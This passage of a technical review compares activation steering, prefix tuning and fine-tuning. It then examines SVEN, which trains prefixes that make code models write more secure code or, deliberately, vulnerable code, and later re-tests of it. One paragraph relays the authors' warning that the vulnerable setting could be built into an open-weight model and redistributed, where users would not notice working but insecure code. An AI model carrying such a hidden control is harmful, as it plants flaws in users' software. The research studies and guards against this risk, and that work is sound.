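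They use calculus to show that, for small changes, editing the activations that enter a feed-forward layer has the same form of effect as editing the layer's first matrices. Fine-tuning the layer's output matrix adds another term, which an edit after the layer can produce but an edit before it cannot. The feed-forward layer accounts for only 40–70% of the size of the whole layer's output, and the rest arrives through the residual stream. They therefore place their edit after the two have been added together. With a small trained function at that point in each layer, they report accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% as many parameters.

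We can conclude little from this result about fixed steering vectors, because Adila and colleagues use "steering" for any edit to the activations. The edit they study depends on the input, which makes it closer to LoRA. They also show that even such an edit is not fully interchangeable with fine-tuning. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The layer turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. Fine-tuning the weights that multiply F(x) can change the first output but not the second, since F(−1) is zero. An activation edit that multiplies the total changes both outputs by the same factor. Combining the two methods can produce any pair of outputs. A fixed vector is more limited than either method in one respect, because it moves both outputs by the same amount and so can't change the gap of 3 between them.

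### The unified view of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues put full weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula:

output = (W + α₁ΔW)x + (b + α₂Δb)

A full update to this part of the network can change both the matrix W and the bias b, LoRA limits ΔW to a product BA, and a steering vector changes only b. The formula is true by construction, since there is nothing else to change. The interesting claim, that a model responds similarly as any of these edits gets stronger, is empirical.

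To test it, they used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They defined preference as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log-odds of their sum. Utility is supposed to measure whether the model can still write something coherent and relevant. If the answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, preference is ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.1 and utility is ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4.

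They trained edits of each kind at one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They also included an untrained mean-difference vector. As they increased the strength from zero, preference rose in a nearly straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell as the edit became stronger in either direction. The curves had much the same shape for weight updates, LoRA and vectors.

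Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model's activations normally lie in a region they call the activation manifold. A small edit keeps an activation near this region, while a large one moves it too far away for the later layers, which did not learn to handle such activations. They expressed this idea as equations and fitted them to the measurements. In most cases, the fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation (R² > 0.95).

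The similarity between the curves is useful evidence that too much strength causes problems for weight edits as well as for steering. The evidence for the manifold explanation is weaker, because the preference equation has nine adjustable numbers, counting separate settings for positive and negative strengths, and a curve that flexible can fit most smooth data. The utility measure also counts only two particular answers, so a model that switched to a good third answer would score worse. Falling utility shows that the two reference answers became less likely, but not necessarily that the text became worse.

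The unified formula covers edits to one part of one layer. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, and people rarely multiply the result by an adjustable strength afterwards. The formula doesn't cover prompts, because they change neither the weights W nor the bias b. Xu and colleagues say that they mostly tested attributes such as sentiment and style, and that long reasoning and safety-critical content remain largely unexplored.

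Edits of the same form can also have very different results. On the psychopathy questions, Gemma's accuracy was 50% without an edit and 53% with the mean-difference vector, but 97–99% with trained vectors of the same size. The trained LoRA and weight edits reached 99–100%. At least in this test, how the vector was found affected accuracy far more than whether the edit changed W or b.

### What a prompt does to the activations

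A prompt changes the activations too, through attention. Suppose that a head's output for some token is z without an instruction. When someone adds the instruction, its tokens take a share s of the head's attention, and the shares of all the other tokens shrink by a factor of 1 − s. If c is the average of the instruction's value vectors, weighted by attention, the new output is

(1 − s)z + sc = z + s(c − z)

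The instruction therefore adds s(c − z) to the head's output. A steering vector adds the same αv every time, but here both s and c − z vary. The share s depends on how well the current token's query matches the instruction's keys, and z depends on the rest of the text. The head's output can change a lot at a token that gives the instruction half of its attention, but it barely changes at one that gives it 1%. In later layers, the effect is more complicated because the instruction has already changed the other tokens' activations. Prefix tuning, which SVEN uses, follows the same formula with trained keys and values instead of an instruction's.

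Heyman and Vandeputte measured the whole effect of an instruction on a model's activations. They gave the model a question with an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and saved its answer. Then they ran the same question and answer through the model without the instruction and took the difference between the two sets of activations at each token. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference had to come from the instruction.

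A fixed steering vector could reproduce these differences if they all pointed the same way and had the same length, but their lengths varied a great deal. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the instruction to be sycophantic shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The large shifts tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become either more or less sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns for other traits and in two other models. They also found that layers that added a lot were interspersed with layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

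They then built a steering method that imitates this. It replaces an activation h with

h + α · max(0, w · h + k) · v

where w, k and v come from training. The expression in the middle sets the strength separately for each token and can be zero. This is close to a rank-one LoRA update, except that it has a cut-off and reads from the same stream that it edits. In one version of the training, they minimised the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the prompt produced. They used only answers in which the prompt had worked, so the method could in principle do better than the prompt it imitated.

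The methods were compared on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), at the strength where their answers were as coherent as those from prompting. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the table gives the average scores. All the vectors in the table except the mean difference come from training on the prompt's activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
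|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the strength per token clearly helped when the method edited a single layer. When it edited all layers, fixed vectors did almost as well, and slightly better on the smallest model. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the activations and found a possible reason. Steering one layer with a fixed vector made that layer's activations less like the prompted ones than they were without steering. A few layers later, however, steering had brought the activations closer to the prompted ones. The later layers apparently respond more strongly to the fixed vector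 at some tokens than at others, which restores part of the prompt's pattern. So although prompts affect some tokens more than others, a steering method may not have to copy this to work.

On AxBench, the all-layer version with strengths set per token scored 0.871 out of 2 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the scores were 1.120 and 1.075. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

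The method did worse on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions about things like format. Across four models, prompting produced the right format in 62–86% of cases. The single-layer version trained to imitate the prompt's activations did so in 22–48%. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained it to make the correct answers more likely, it reached 55–66%. For several kinds of instruction, the imitation training barely reduced the error, which suggests that a single direction cannot represent what the prompt does. Some instructions also specify a number, such as two sections, and one vector cannot represent both "two" and "three". Combining the version trained on correct answers with the prompt worked better than the prompt alone on all four models, though the answers became slightly less coherent.

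### Security hints and the safety vector

Yan and Yao tested whether prompting with their security hints pushes the activations in roughly the same direction as a steering vector that also makes code safer. For each weakness type, they chose the attention head that most affected the model's preference for safe code when switched off. They averaged the head's output over the answer tokens, with and without the hints, and took the difference between the two averages. They included only prompts where the hints had changed the code from vulnerable to safe.

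The hints shifted the head's output by about 0.13 on the head's own scale, compared with about 0.02 for ordinary variation between prompts. But the shift was almost perpendicular to the safety vector that Yan and Yao had learned from pairs of safe and vulnerable code, with a cosine similarity between −0.02 and 0.02 for all five weakness types. They conclude that the hints and the vector affect different parts of the model's computation and could complement each other.

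This result is surprising. The safety vector is the average difference between safe and vulnerable code at that head, and the hints had turned vulnerable code into safe code, so some overlap would seem natural. Even two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions, the size of one head's output, typically have a cosine of about 0.09, positive or negative. Five values below 0.02 are smaller than chance would usually produce, so the measurement is worth repeating.

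It also covers only one head for each weakness type. The hints may make code safer through other heads, some of which may push in the same direction as the steering vector. Averaging over the whole answer could also hide a strong shift at a few tokens, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts tend to act through such shifts. The hints and the vector may well be complementary, but adding the hints to Yan and Yao's best steering method improved the combined score for security and correctness on only two of the five weakness types.

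## How does SVEN guide a model towards secure code?

SVEN makes a code-writing model produce more secure programs, or deliberately less secure ones, without changing its weights. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained a short sequence of vectors that the model attends to as if they came before the user's code, whereas Yan and Yao computed their safety vector from recorded activations. He and Vechev measured the security rate, which is the share of valid generated programs in which a static analyser finds no target flaw. SVEN raised this rate from 59.1% to 92.3% on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model for writing programs.

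He and Vechev call the task controlled code generation. The model receives an ordinary prompt, such as the first lines of a function, together with a property c, which is either "secure" or "vulnerable". It writes the rest one token at a time, as usual, but each probability now depends on c as well as on the text so far:

P(program | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The generated program also has to work, because a model that answered every request with an empty function would be secure but useless. The same requirement applies to the "vulnerable" setting, which He and Vechev included to test how insecure a model can become. They warn that someone could build this setting into an open-weight model and redistribute it. Users would be unlikely to notice if the code still worked.

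Most security tools look for or repair flaws in finished programs. Controlled code generation guides the model as it writes the code, so it doesn't need a flaw detector while the model runs.

### Two learned prefixes

A model's key-value cache is normally empty before the first token. SVEN fills the start of it with trained numbers, called a prefix. Each position in the prefix has a key and a value for every attention head in every layer, just as a real token would. These positions don't correspond to any text, so the model computes no queries or residual stream for them. All tokens in the user's prompt and the model's output attend to the prefix.

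Li and Liang introduced this technique in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). A written instruction also puts keys and values into the cache, but its wording and the model's weights determine what they are. Training can set a prefix's keys and values freely at every layer. When Li and Liang trained only the embeddings of the extra positions and let the model compute the rest, performance dropped significantly.

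Even varying a single input embedding freely can produce more different completions than varying a single token. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the token with an embedding vector and varied that instead, they found at least 46,812.

SVEN has one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Each prefix has 5 positions for the 350-million-parameter CodeGen, 8 for the 2.7-billion version and 12 for the 6.1-billion version. The 2.7-billion model has 32 layers, each with 2,560 numbers for a token's keys and another 2,560 for its values. One position takes 32 × 2 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers, so a prefix of eight takes 1.3 million. The two prefixes together are about 0.1% the size of the model. He and Vechev trained them jointly,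 which took about an hour for this model. A user who only wants secure code can discard the other prefix.

The original prefix-tuning method trains a small network to generate the prefix, then discards the network. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen et al., 2024) found that generating the prefix this way is a key factor in matching full fine-tuning. It makes the prefix's keys and values share a structure, so training needs fewer examples. He and Vechev optimise SVEN's prefixes directly, so SVEN might improve if a network generated them during training, although Le and colleagues tested vision and language tasks, not code security.

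### Learning from a security fix

The training data consists of functions before and after a security fix. In one of them, from a Python web application, the fix changes a single line:

```
before:  content = await self.content
after:   content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The next line of the function turns the content into part of a web page. If a user has put a script into the content, the first version passes it on, and visitors' browsers may run it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The function `markupsafe.escape` replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as text, which makes the script harmless.

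He and Vechev label the first version vulnerable and the second secure. Nearly all the code is the same in both, so a prefix trained to imitate every token of the secure version would mostly learn what this particular application looks like. They assume that only the changed code determines security and that the rest is neutral. They record this in a mask m, with mₜ = 1 if token t belongs to the changed code and mₜ = 0 otherwise.

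He and Vechev considered several ways to decide what counts as changed. Comparing the two versions character by character is the most precise, and it marks only `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket in the secure version. But this fix only adds characters, so the comparison marks nothing in the vulnerable version, which would then contribute little to training. They therefore use character-level masks for secure programs and line-level masks for vulnerable ones. In the example, the mask for the vulnerable version covers the whole line `content = await self.content`.

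This doesn't help when a fix only adds whole new lines, such as a missing null-pointer check, because the old version has no changed lines and its mask is empty. The vulnerable prefix can then learn about the flaw only from the secure version, by making the added check less likely.

### Three losses

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the prefixes are from doing what He and Vechev want. The loss has three parts. In the formulas, P(xₜ | c) is the probability of token xₜ given the preceding text and the prefix for property c. The opposite property is c′, and P(xₜ) is the token's probability under the original model, given the same text.

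Language modelling loss: L₁ = −Σ mₜ · ln P(xₜ | c)

Contrastive loss: L₂ = −Σ mₜ · ln [P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | c′))]

KL loss: L₃ = Σ (1 − mₜ) · KL(P(· | c) ‖ P(·))

The language modelling and contrastive losses apply only to changed code. The language modelling loss falls when the matching prefix makes the actual token more likely. The contrastive loss falls when the matching prefix makes that token more likely than the opposite prefix does.

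Take the token that begins `markupsafe` in the secure version. Suppose that it has a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable prefix. The contrastive loss for this token is

−ln(0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)) = −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.288

If training lowers the second probability to 0.02, the loss becomes

−ln(0.6 / (0.6 + 0.02)) ≈ 0.033

The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.002 would also give a loss of 0.033, even though the model would then rarely generate the call with the secure prefix. The language modelling loss prevents this because it rises from −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to −ln 0.06 ≈ 2.81.

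The KL loss applies to unchanged code. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · ln [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Suppose that at the start of the next line the original model gives `return` a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1. If the prefix changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15. It is zero only if the prefix leaves the probabilities as they were. The purpose of this part is to preserve the model's ability to write working code.

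The total loss is L = L₁ + 4·L₂ + w·L₃, where the KL weight w is 1.6 for the two smaller CodeGen models and 2.0 for the largest. He and Vechev varied both weights on the 2.7-billion-parameter model. When they raised the contrastive weight above 4, the prefixes still controlled security, but the code solved significantly fewer programming problems. A KL weight below 1.6 also left functional correctness below the original model's, and a higher one weakened the control over security.

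The SVEN paper acknowledges that the KL loss protects functional correctness only indirectly. The loss compares probabilities one token at a time, whereas a single wrong token can make a program fail. The paper suggests rewarding programs that pass unit tests, which would measure correctness directly.

They also write that the KL loss does not conflict with the other two because it acts on different code. This is true within a single program but not quite across a pair, because the two versions have different masks. In the secure version, the tokens `content =` are unchanged code, so the KL loss keeps the secure prefix's predictions for them close to the original model's. In the vulnerable version, the same tokens belong to the changed line, so the contrastive loss makes them less likely with the secure prefix. The conflict can't be very harmful, since the mixed masks outperformed program-level,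 line-level and character-level masks. The program-level masks, which treat the whole program as changed, gave the worst results.

### Why they checked the commits by hand

The data set contains 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions, 760 in Python and 846 in C or C++. He and Vechev chose nine weakness types that are on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, that a program can test for automatically, and for which they found more than 40 good fixes.

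| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Functions | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | User input becomes part of a database command | 408 | Python |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads memory outside an array | 290 | C/C++ |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | User input becomes part of a system command | 212 | Nearly all Python |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | The program uses a pointer that points to nothing | 156 | C/C++ |
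| Use after free (CWE-416) | The program uses memory it has already released | 128 | C/C++ |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A user's file path leads outside the permitted folder | 114 | Both |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | The program writes to memory outside an array | 112 | C/C++ |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | User input runs as a script on a web page | 100 | Mostly Python |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | A number becomes too large for its type | 86 | C/C++ |

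The fixes come from three existing collections of GitHub commits, which are saved sets of code changes. CrossVul and Big-Vul draw on public records of known vulnerabilities and contain mostly C and C++. VUDENC covers Python, and its commits come from a keyword search of the messages programmers write to describe their changes.

This search returned some false matches. VUDENC lists one commit as a fix for path traversal because its message contains words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only renames a directory. Commits from the vulnerability records usually contain a real fix, but often alongside unrelated changes. In one, the programmer also tidied a function, and a mask would have marked the tidying as relevant to security. Other fixes were too specific. One used a bounds check that exists only in the network tool tcpdump, so learning it would not help a prefix with other code.

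No program could reliably sort out these cases, so He and Vechev inspected the commits themselves and extracted the pairs that were true fixes. To test whether this helped, they also trained prefixes on every changed function in the same commits. That gave them 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many, but these prefixes did worse on both security and functional correctness.

The curated set covers nine types of flaw unevenly. A quarter of the functions concern SQL injection, and these average 18 lines. Integer overflow has only 43 pairs, and functions with out-of-bounds writes average 199 lines. A single training run includes all nine types, so the same secure prefix has to handle all of them. He and Vechev preferred this because a developer wants protection against many flaws at once and may not know in advance which one is likely.

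### What a prefix does to attention

Like a written instruction, a prefix takes a share of each head's attention away from the text. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derive exactly how large this share is. (Their first author is not the He who developed SVEN.) Let q be the current token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ the keys and values of the text, and aᵢ and bᵢ the keys and values of the prefix. Leaving out the usual scaling of the scores, define

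T = Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

S = Σ exp(q · aᵢ)

The head averages all the values, text and prefix alike, in proportion to these exponentials:

output = [Σ exp(q · kⱼ) vⱼ + Σ exp(q · aᵢ) bᵢ] / (T + S)

Without a prefix, the output would be the first sum divided by T. With only the prefix, it would be the second sum divided by S. So the first sum equals T times the attention to the text alone, and the second equals S times the attention to the prefix alone. With λ = S / (T + S), this gives

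output = (1 − λ) · attention to the text + λ · attention to the prefix

As with an instruction, the share λ depends on the query. If the prefix has more than one position, the attention to the prefix also depends on the query, because different queries weight the positions differently.

Suppose that a head's output for some token would be (3, 1) without a prefix, and that the prefix has one position with the value (3, 6). If T = 4 and S = 1, then λ = 0.2 and the output is

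0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (3, 6) = (3, 2)

If a token's query matches the prefix's key better, S might be 12. Then λ = 0.75 and the output is (3, 4.75). If λ is 0.2 again but the original output is (3, 9), the result is (3, 8.4), so the second number falls instead of rising. A steering vector of (0, 1) would have raised it by 1 in all three cases. The prefix moves each output part of the way towards a target, so it is more like partial clamping than addition.

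He and colleagues used the formula to compare prefix tuning with adapters, which are small trained networks inserted into a model's layers. Both use the current activations to compute a change, and the number of prefix positions plays the same role as the width of the adapter. LoRA fits the same pattern but has no nonlinear step or share λ. A prefix can edit only the outputs of attention heads, while the other methods can also be applied to the feed-forward layers.

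The share λ also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each of eight prefix positions contributes 10 to S and each text token contributes 1 to T. After 50 tokens of text, λ is 80/130, or about 0.62. After 1,000 tokens, it is 80/1,080, or about 0.07. A longer prefix would keep a larger share as the text grows, but it would leave little attention for the text at the start. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, consider this trade-off the main reason prefix tuning does worse than LoRA on recent models. It did worse on all three benchmarks where they compared the two with similar numbers of parameters.

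This could be a problem for SVEN in long source files. Training can partly compensate by finding keys that match many queries, and He and Vechev trained on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. But the example prompts in their paper are under a dozen lines long, and completing a short function is an easier test than adding a function to the end of a large file.

### What a prefix cannot do

Petrov and colleagues point out that, by this formula, prefix tuning cannot change the ratio between the attention a head gives to two text tokens. Suppose their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix that takes a share of 0.2 reduces these to 0.6 and 0.2, but the ratio is still three to one. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

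The direction of the shift is also limited. A head's attention to the prefix produces a mixture of the prefix's value vectors, so a prefix with eight positions can pull the head's output only towards mixtures of eight vectors. The range may be even narrower in practice. Petrov and colleagues found that attention to trained prefixes was divided between the positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. The target would then be almost constant, and only the strength of the pull would vary. They did not study SVEN, but if its prefixes behave the same way, they are closer to a fixed steering vector than the general formula suggests.

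To find out whether these limits matter, they trained tiny transformers on artificial tasks. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the new task required the opposite.

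The result was very different when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on a random mix of four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each. With nothing to indicate which task to do, the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised the model's accuracy on it to 90–98%. With a prefix, a deeper model could also combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.

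They then tried to teach a model to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred, which none of the original tasks required. A rank-one LoRA update reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%, so a lack of parameters alone doesn't explain the failure.

Two other studies support the idea that a prefix mainly draws out abilities the model already learned in training. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes worked well on a trained GPT-2, but when the model had random weights they did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). They treat a prompt as evidence from which the model infers its task, and they argue that some tasks require changing the weights.

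Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that prefix tuning is weak because it can't change attention. In their experiments on large models, prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably and still performed badly. This doesn't refute the derivation by Petrov and colleagues, which holds the activations entering a layer fixed. Petrov and colleagues themselves show that a prefix in one layer changes the activations that reach the next, and therefore the attention there. Their limit is strict only in the first layer, and a 32-layer model has many later layers where attention can change. They also say that they mostly studied toy problems and that how much the limits matter for large models is an open question.

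They also left open whether a prefix could in principle make some pretrained model compute any function. The title of a later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), indicates that it can. This is compatible with the LoRA experiment, because a method that can compute any function in principle may still need far more parameters than its rivals.

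These limits are probably less serious for SVEN than they sound. CodeGen wrote secure code in more than half of the tests without a prefix, so it had already learned many of the safe patterns and mainly needed to use them more often. In one of He and Vechev's examples, the model was asked to load a YAML file, and the secure prefix made it more likely to call `yaml.safe_load`. No function in the training set called `safe_load`, so knowledge of the name must have come from CodeGen itself. He and Vechev suspect that other functions in the data with names beginning in `safe_` made this call more likely.

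### Is SVEN activation steering?

Whether SVEN counts as activation steering depends on how broadly one uses the term. SVEN leaves the weights alone, changes the activations while the model runs, and is easy to remove. He and Vechev call the prefix a set of initial "hidden states" and write that it steers the model, which helps explain the label. If activation steering means any change to a model's activations at run time, SVEN qualifies, but so does an ordinary prompt.

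SVEN extends the key-value cache with a trained prefix. Each attention head's scores determine how much the prefix changes that head's output at each token, so the edit depends on the input. SVEN is more accurately called prefix tuning than steering in the narrower sense of adding a steering vector.

SVEN has no equivalent of the steering strength α, because the loss weights used in training fix how strongly the prefix acts. Reversing the sign of the secure prefix does not produce the vulnerable one, so He and Vechev had to train both. In principle, an operator could change the strength by adding a constant to the prefix's attention scores, and adding ln 2 would double S. He and Vechev did not test this, and a prefix trained at one strength might not work well at another.

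SVEN's success is also poor evidence that security corresponds to a direction in activation space. Training the prefixes did not require finding such a direction, and the losses depend only on token probabilities. The prefixes could work through many small changes that differ between weakness types, and a single vector might not be able to reproduce them.

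## How well does SVEN work, and has the result held up?

SVEN made CodeGen's programs far more secure by the measure He and Vechev used in 2023. Researchers who later checked whether the same programs also worked found a much smaller benefit. Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures.

### Security rate, pass@k and secure-pass@1

To measure the security rate, He and Vechev sampled 25 programs for each prompt, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and calculated the share of the remaining programs in which CodeQL found no target flaw. A program could count as secure without doing what the prompt asked.

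Researchers usually judge functional correctness with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. The standard score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53. A model's score is the average over all the problems.

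*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed secure-pass@k. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only the programs that pass both the unit tests and the security checks.

Suppose that a model writes ten different valid programs for a prompt, and then ten more with some security method switched on:

| | Without the method | With the method |
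|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 4 | 3 |
| Vulnerable but working | 4 | 1 |
| Secure but broken | 1 | 6 |
| Vulnerable and broken | 1 | 0 |
| Security rate | 50% | 90% |
| pass@1 | 80% | 40% |
| secure-pass@1 | 40% | 30% |

The security rate rises by 40 points, but most of the additional programs counted as secure don't work, and a developer who takes the first suggestion is less likely than before to get code that is both secure and working.

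Removing duplicates can also distort the security rate. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once. The nine copies count as one, so the security rate is 50%, although only one of the ten programs is secure.

### The 2023 results

He and Vechev tested SVEN on 18 scenarios, two for each of the nine weakness types in its training data. They adapted the scenarios from Pearce and colleagues' earlier evaluation of GitHub Copilot. Each scenario gives the start of a program, usually with a comment describing what the rest should do, such as read a file that a user has requested from a particular folder. They sampled programs with ten random seeds, which gave up to 4,500 programs for each model and prefix.

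Without a prefix, CodeGen's security rate was around 60% at all three sizes, and the secure prefixes raised each above 85%. The 2.7-billion-parameter version did best, going from 59.1% to 92.3%. Its vulnerable prefix lowered the rate to 36.8%.

These figures are for a sampling temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At 0.1, where it rarely does, the secure prefix reached 100% in 16 of the 18 scenarios. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the same prefix somewhat more effective, but it made little difference to the overall rate without a prefix.

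The secure prefix raised the security rate to 100% or nearly 100% for SQL injection, out-of-bounds reads and cross-site scripting. In one scenario, the program has to return an item from a list of three. CodeGen often checked only that the index was below 3, so a negative index could crash the program. With the secure prefix, it almost always checked both bounds. The security rate for null pointers rose a lot but stayed well below 100%. In one of the two use-after-free scenarios, where the program saves data to a buffer and a file, the secure prefix lowered the security rate by 11.3 points.

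Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev measured correctness separately, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. They ran each model at four temperatures and reported the best pass@k score for each k. They also trained prefixes for two other open code models, InCoder and SantaCoder.

| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, secure prefix | pass@100, original | pass@100, secure prefix |
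|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| CodeGen, 6.1 billion | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| InCoder, 6.7 billion | 15.7% | 16.8% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SantaCoder, 1.3 billion | 13.8% | 13.2% | 38.5% | 37.3% |

He and Vechev conclude that SVEN "closely matches" the original models. This is fair for pass@100, where the scores differ by at most 1.3 points, but less fair for pass@1, which matters most to someone who takes the first suggestion. The largest fall in pass@1 was on the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, which lost 2.3 points, or about a sixth of its original score. He and Vechev gave no error margins for these scores, but pass@1 fell on four of the five models and rose only on InCoder, so SVEN probably does reduce correctness somewhat.

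A more basic limitation of HumanEval as a test of SVEN is that its problems have little to do with security, so its scores don't measure whether the programs that CodeQL judged secure in the 18 scenarios worked.

### Unseen weaknesses and missing comparisons

He and Vechev also tested the prefixes for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen on weakness types absent from the training data. On 12 scenarios covering four such types, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 53.4% to 77.1%. On 17 scenarios covering another 13 types, the rate rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. The prefix helped with hard-coded passwords, for example, but lowered the rate by 19.9 percentage points in one scenario about file permissions. They suspect that the training data had no relevant examples for the types where the prefix didn't help. That would fit with the prefix making CodeGen use certain safe coding patterns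 more often, which help against some unseen flaws but not others.

The SVEN paper tested robustness with 16 variations of a single SQL injection prompt, including misspellings, rephrased comments, a different database library and an extra function that ran database commands insecurely. CodeGen's security rate fluctuated without the secure prefix but stayed at 100% with it. SQL injection is the best-covered flaw in the training data, so this was a favourable case.

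Ablations that changed one part of SVEN at a time supported He and Vechev's choice of loss weights, masks and hand-checked data. When they replaced the prefix with the comment "The following code is secure", security did not change. That is weak evidence about current assistants, because CodeGen had no training in following instructions.

For the paper's only fine-tuned baseline, He and Vechev trained CodeGen's weights on the same data, with code comments as security labels. The comments still did not control security, and the model lost its ability to write correct code. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, since the same research group later fine-tuned other models for security with good results. The paper did not test LoRA or train the model's weights with SVEN's own losses.

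The evaluation also can't show whether SVEN's results vary more than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The ten seeds changed which programs the model wrote, but the trained prefix was the same each time, so the confidence intervals include variation from sampling but not from training. A comparison would require training several prefixes and several fine-tuned models, each from a different seed, and testing them all on the same prompts.

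### Testing security and correctness together

Fu and colleagues tested the released secure prefix for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen on CodeGuard+, their own benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python. They reworked prompts from earlier security tests to make the results easier to check, and added unit tests. For example, they changed an instruction to "unsubscribe" an email address into one to delete it from the database. A program counted as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second static analyser, Sonar, flagged it.

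Fu and colleagues chose tokens in two ways. Nucleus sampling, which He and Vechev had also used, draws each token at random after discarding the least likely ones. Beam sampling develops several partial programs in parallel and, at each step, randomly chooses which continuations to keep, favouring the more probable ones. The table gives percentages averaged over ten random seeds. The last column, pass@1 minus secure-pass@1, is the share of programs that worked but had a flagged flaw.

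| | Security rate | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Working but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, nucleus sampling | 53.65 | 49.89 | 26.07 | 23.82 |
| SVEN, nucleus sampling | 71.91 | 42.95 | 29.14 | 13.81 |
| CodeGen, beam sampling | 54.08 | 61.35 | 33.77 | 27.58 |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 67.42 | 55.24 | 36.30 | 18.94 |

With nucleus sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points but secure-pass@1 by only 3, because fewer of its programs worked. Fu and colleagues conclude that SVEN improves security by sacrificing correctness.

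The last column is more favourable to SVEN. The share of programs that worked but had a flagged flaw fell by 10 points, while the share of secure, working programs rose by about three and the share of broken programs by about seven. A developer will usually notice a broken program, but a vulnerable program that works may reach users. SVEN was therefore still useful on this benchmark, though it did not preserve CodeGen's ability to write working code.

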